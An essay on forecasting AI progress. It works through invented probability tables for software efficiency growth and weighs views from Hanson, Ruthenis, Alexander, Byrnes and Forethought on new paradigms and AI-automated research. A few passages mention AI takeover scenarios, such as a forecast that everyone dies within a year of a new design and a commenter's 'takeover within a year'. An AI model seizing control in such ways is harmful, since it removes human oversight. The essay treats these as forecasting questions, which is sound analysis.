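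People would be the main expense. If teams' gains typically differed by a factor of about 1.65 for reasons unrelated to the codebase, a trial with ten teams on each side could reliably detect only a difference that was nearly twofold or larger. With three researchers per team, at an assumed $500,000 a year each, that trial would cost $15 million before compute. Detecting a 25% difference would take about 80 teams on each side and $120 million.

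AI research agents could make the trial much cheaper, because an experimenter can start many identical copies from the same point. If each run used $5,000 of compute, 160 runs would cost $800,000. The results would apply directly only to agents, which may find a tangled design easier or harder to work with than people do.

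## What uncertainty about architecture should do to a forecast

Nobody has run the experiments that would settle how much architecture slows or speeds progress, so forecasters have to work without them. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argues for wide margins of error rather than a forecast calculated from the most convincing story. He avoids technical arguments because he suspects that most people decide what they want to believe and then look for evidence to support it.

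A forecaster can quantify such margins by giving each story a probability, calculating the outcome under each, and combining the results only at the end.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, for the foreseeable future, software progress could be twofold a year if elaborate designs have become hard to improve, fourfold if architecture makes little difference, or eightfold if better designs keep increasing the gains from research and compute. These numbers are invented.

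| Yearly growth in efficiency | Probability | Gain after five years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.3 | 32× | 10.0 |
| 4× | 0.5 | 1,024× | 5.0 |
| 8× | 0.2 | 32,768× | 3.3 |

The median gain after five years is 1,024-fold. The mean is about 7,100-fold, and more than 90% of it comes from the eightfold row, which has only a one-in-five probability. Averaging the yearly rates first gives 4.2-fold a year, which compounds to only about 1,300-fold over five years.

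The two averages differ because the unknown rate persists from year to year. If the rate were drawn independently each year from the same three possibilities, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the expected gain would be 4.2^5, or about 1,300. But a field that has settled on a hard-to-improve design will probably have several slow years in a row. Doubt about architecture therefore has a larger effect on longer forecasts.

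Uncertainty about architecture does not necessarily push forecast dates back. Someone certain of fourfold annual growth would expect a thousandfold gain in five years. With the probabilities in the table, the median is still five years, with a 20% chance that the gain takes 3.3 years and a 30% chance that it takes ten. The average wait rises to 6.1 years because the slow case adds more years than the fast case removes. But the same uncertainty also raises the average gain after five years, so reporting only one of these averages will make uncertainty look like a reason to expect faster or slower progress.

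The forecaster needs evidence for the twofold row in particular to justify a later median. Our not understanding what architecture does is equally a reason to doubt that progress will be slow, so it doesn't count as such evidence.

The example also leaves out hardware. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 8.2-fold, 16.4-fold or 32.8-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes 3.3, 2.5 or 2.0 years. The gap between the slowest and fastest cases shrinks from almost seven years to just over one. Uncertainty about architecture therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects the supply of chips to stall. This calculation assumes that hardware and software gains are independent, which is wrong for software improvements whose gains depend on scale.

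### Forecasting from past trends

In *AI Architecture*, Robin Hanson says past track records are the best basis for estimating future progress. He finds recent advances exciting, but thinks the frequency and lumpiness of architectural innovations are still within their usual long-term range. To him, language models look about as impressive as the best new systems of each earlier decade did in their time. He doubts that more hardware and data alone would give them human-level ability across most tasks, so he thinks the question is how fast the necessary changes in architecture will come.

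Hanson also roughly estimates that architecture has probably contributed less than hardware, since better algorithms have produced gains about as large as better hardware has, and architecture is only one part of the algorithms. A forecaster who followed him would put most of the probability on the long-run average rate of progress and little on the extremes.

He then argues from economics that the share of world income spent on AI systems is still far below what it would be in an economy dominated by AI. A commenter on his post objected that if AI made labour very cheap, it could do most of the world's farming, building and cleaning and still account for a small share of spending. It is also hard to infer timing from a small share without knowing how fast it is growing. A share of 0.1% that doubled every year would pass half of all income in nine years.

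AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar position. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) It considers any particular sudden jump quite unlikely by default, and finds the arguments that AGI is a special case uncompelling, though not decisively so. But one forum commenter went through about 50 technologies and found that big discontinuities were much more common than the 5% then under discussion. How common they appear depends heavily on which technologies one picks and what counts as a jump.

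### What the last big change of architecture did

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expects a sharper break. He predicts that language models will face steep diminishing returns in general ability and will not lead to AGI. He expects someone to find a different approach in roughly 5–15 years, probably in the 2030s. It might be a slight change to the language-model architecture or something completely new. He writes that, by default, everyone will die within a year of its discovery.

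The diminishing returns have not appeared in Epoch AI's index. Ruthenis had already argued that benchmarks don't measure what people think they do, so this result need not change his mind. But he also said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions, and models have become much better at mathematics since then.

A commenter on his post argued against a sudden break. An innovation that caused a takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress, would have to speed up progress about eightfold. But when transformers replaced LSTMs, the slope of Epoch AI's graph of language-model performance changed by less than a factor of two. The commenter thought that if a big innovation led to AGI around 2033, the new architecture would more likely appear in about 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

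The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, provide a rough check on the commenter's range. They imply that, with the same growth in compute, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls 1.4 times as fast for the transformer. That is close to the bottom of the range, although both figures come from the same historical event.

In the worked example, a field growing fourfold a year would grow eightfold a year if progress sped up by a factor of 1.5 (4^1.5 = 8), and sixteenfold if it sped up by a factor of two. If the change came after three years, a thousandfold gain would take 4.0 to 4.3 years instead of 5.0, and a millionfold gain would take 6.5 to 7.6 years instead of 10. An architecture like this would hardly affect a forecast for the next few years, but would matter a great deal for more distant milestones.

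Ruthenis replied that the best technology for a job often doesn't descend from the previous best one. Cars, for example, didn't come from breeding better horses. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that performance can improve smoothly even when the technology changes. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators could contaminate the ice with ammonia. Of the examples they discussed, only rockets seemed to be a jump. Ruthenis guessed that new approaches start out poor and become commercially viable as soon as they are slightly better than the old ones, which would make the change look smooth.

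Under the scaling formula, adopting a better design would cause a thousandfold jump only if developers had overlooked it for a very long time or if it differed from current designs much more than the transformer did from the LSTM. A new design that started level with the old one and had the same exponent advantage as the transformer had over the LSTM would reach a thousandfold gain only after nearly eight tenfold increases in compute, which would take more than 12 years at 4.1-fold growth a year.

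### How long until a new paradigm?

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI would not be safely in the distant future even if, as some people expect, today's fast progress stops until researchers find a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach to building AI. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He expects an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in 16 years.

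He also gives a 25% chance that the next advance will come within three to five years. A common version of Lindy's law explains these figures. If the last advance was T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t)

The chance of a longer wait falls to three-quarters when t = T/3, which is three years for the transformer and just over five for deep learning, and to one half when t = T. It falls to 25% only after 27 years for the next transformer and 48 years for the next deep learning, so the formula supports long forecasts as well as short ones.

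The result also depends on a single gap and on which advance is the starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the 2024 introduction of models that reason at length before answering. If that counts as a paradigm, the median wait drops to two years. He considers the estimates an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly help them. Ideas may have become harder to find, but he thinks that having more researchers usually offsets this.

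His second argument is that progress under a new paradigm would probably continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computing power now exists. Leading laboratories also have little reason to risk a new approach while the old one still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have.

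The pause may last longer than a few months. MiniMax needed new software, new tests and a full training run to judge one change to its attention mechanism. But a pause matters less than the growth rate after it. In the worked example, a two-year pause would delay the median date for a thousandfold gain from five years to seven. If growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same gain would take ten years even without a pause. Alexander offers little evidence that the rate would stay the same, and the replacement of the LSTM suggests it could rise.

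### Byrnes's case for a sudden change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks extrapolation will fail completely. He expects that language models will never reach AGI and that a different paradigm will, using very little computing power. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated in 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, yet people have used that one design to develop farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple core algorithm for intelligence exists, and that language models lack it.

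Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip. Once the new approach did anything impressive, he thinks it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far surpass people. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take at most about two years. Such a fast rise in capabilities, which forecasters call a sharp takeoff, would not require AI systems to improve themselves, because the new design would be easy to improve.

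One commenter who objected to his post expected a weaker version of the new paradigm to come first, possibly combined with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. Someone would train a less efficient superhuman system on a huge cluster, probably more than a year before anyone could train one on a gaming chip. The commenter also argued that a simple core does not guarantee fast development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed years to get from that core to today's systems.

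A second objection was that evolution works by small steps. If each step had to be useful when it appeared, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers might find a few, build a modest AGI, and then need a long time to find the rest. Someone else answered that people copying the brain could discover the pieces in a different order. For example, an engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is added.

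Byrnes answered that a partial version would not attract attention, because language models can already do so much, and that the new approach would be nearly finished by the time it did something they couldn't. He also asked what could hold it back at that stage. His critic replied that inefficiency could, since early versions might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain, and it would take a while to close that gap.

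The history of AI supports the critics more than it supports Byrnes. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and machine learning methods have usually been expensive when they first worked and become cheap only later. But that history mostly concerns changes within one broad approach, and Byrnes is predicting a change of approach. The brain shows that learning with far less data is possible, but not that researchers would find the necessary algorithm all at once.

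A forecaster who doubts Byrnes can still include his scenario at a low probability. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to a new paradigm that cuts the compute needed a thousandfold within four years, and shrinks the other three probabilities in proportion. The chance of a thousandfold gain within four years rises from 20% to 28%, while the median time to that gain stays at five years. If the thousandfold jump came on top of fourfold yearly growth, however, the mean gain after five years would rise from about 7,100-fold to about 109,000-fold. The mean would then be a poor headline figure, because almost all of it would come from a scenario the forecaster considers unlikely.

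### When AI systems do the research

So far the rate of progress has been held fixed, but AI systems that did AI research could change it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would keep accelerating, even with no new hardware, if AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

They estimate that software efficiency for language models doubles about every six months, which is the fourfold yearly growth in the worked example. This is a compromise between two rates. Training efficiency doubles about every eight months (2.8-fold a year), while the cost of running models halves about every four months (eightfold a year). They consider the second rate too fast for software alone, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

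They also look at algorithms outside AI, in case a future paradigm differs greatly from today's. For large datasets, nearly half of algorithm families hardly became more efficient over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. By this comparison, an unfamiliar paradigm has roughly a three-in-four chance of improving no faster than the rate in the twofold row. That is probably too pessimistic, since developers would be unlikely to adopt a paradigm that had stopped improving.

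Two forces then work against each other. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder to find. The balance depends on r, the return on research effort. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If the workforce doubles each time efficiency does, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. With r above 1, the doublings get faster, and with r below 1, they get slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

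| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Two weeks | 1.9 years |
| 1.0 | Six months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | One year | 7.2 years |

Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They acknowledge that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new model may take months to train. The table doesn't account for either obstacle. They think AI researchers could plausibly work around both.

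Scale dependence affects how r should be estimated. If some past gains came from running the same algorithms with more compute, they should not count as returns on research when compute is constant. Forethought's August 2026 note compares growing and constant compute, using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP.

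Suppose cumulative research effort doubled every year over that period. The seven-month figure gives an r of 1.7 and the 13-month figure gives 0.9, so the correction alone would change the conclusion from accelerating progress to slowing progress. If cumulative effort grew by only 50% a year, r would be about 2.9 with the first figure and 1.6 with the second, and progress would accelerate in both cases. The conclusion depends on how fast research effort grew as well as on architecture.

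Most of the gain at 10^18 FLOP also comes from a single change, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Without another change that large, progress at constant compute would be even slower.

The same evidence can also raise the estimate. Forethought suggests thinking of improvements as pools that open up as compute grows. Some ideas help only in large models, so nobody can find them until large experiments are possible. If AI systems took over research after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, they might find many improvements that are out of reach at today's scale, and past progress at 10^18 FLOP would be a poor guide to their progress.

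The argument for a lower estimate is stronger for now because it rests on a calculation, while nobody has measured how many ideas remain to be found at larger scales. But the calculation covers only the loss in the first stage of training, and much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this method probably works better at larger scale too, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but no experiment has clearly measured this effect. A forecaster should probably move some probability from the fast row to the slow one when compute is constant, and keep a wide range.

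### Limits on compute and limits on research

Policy proposals also depend on these assumptions. One proposal for an international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a capped run after five years would match a run 243 times larger today. The proposal would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, which it acknowledges is controversial. If efficiency at constant compute doubles only every 13 months, the five-year gain is about 25-fold. The cap would still weaken, but far more slowly, so there would be less need to restrict research.

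As Forethought describes it, *AI 2040* would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Scale-dependent improvements would make this hard, because they become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because it might still be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. A forecaster who expects the plan to slow algorithmic progress should still assign substantial probability to its failing to do so.

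### Observations that should change the forecast

New evidence should move the probabilities according to how much more likely it is under one rate than another. The forecaster multiplies each rate's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The original probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the chances in the second column are again invented.

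| Observation | Chance of seeing it at 2×, 4× and 8× growth | Updated probabilities | Chance of a thousandfold gain within four years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 20% | 5 years |
| In a well-controlled experiment, elaborate designs fall behind as compute grows | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.59, 0.37, 0.05 | 5% | 10 years |
| In the same experiment, they keep their lead | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.10, 0.59, 0.31 | 31% | 5 years |
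| One laboratory falls behind after a complicated redesign | 0.5, 0.4, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.17 | 17% | 5 years |
| A new harness produces a sudden jump on one benchmark | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 20% | 5 years |

The controlled experiment matters most because few other things could explain its result. DeepSeek's widening gap in early 2026 is more like the fourth row. It should move a forecaster only slightly towards slower growth, because a chip shortage could have caused it just as easily. The median jumps from five years to ten in the second row partly because the example allows only three rates. With a continuous range of rates, it would move more smoothly.

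Yearly estimates of software progress are also useful but noisy. Suppose a study finds twofold growth, and such studies are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The probability of the twofold row rises from 0.30 to 0.48 and that of the eightfold row falls from 0.20 to 0.04, but the median wait stays at five years. A second study with the same result and independent errors would raise the twofold row's probability to 0.62 and the median wait to ten years. If both studies shared a bias, such as the one Whitfill describes, the second would change the probabilities much less.

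Someone forecasting AI-automated research should pay particular attention to progress at constant compute. If efficiency kept growing fourfold a year while the largest training runs stayed the same size, scale dependence could not explain the growth, and an r above 1 would be more plausible. A lower r would be more likely if efficiency grew quickly only when training runs did.

Early evidence about Byrnes's prediction is much harder to find. A system that used little compute and did important intellectual work beyond the reach of language models would be strong evidence for it, but he expects such a system to appear only shortly before it far surpasses people. Its absence until then is therefore only weak evidence against his prediction. If a forecaster gives his view a 10% probability, and would expect a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual in the next year if it were right, a quiet year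 should lower that probability only to about 9%.
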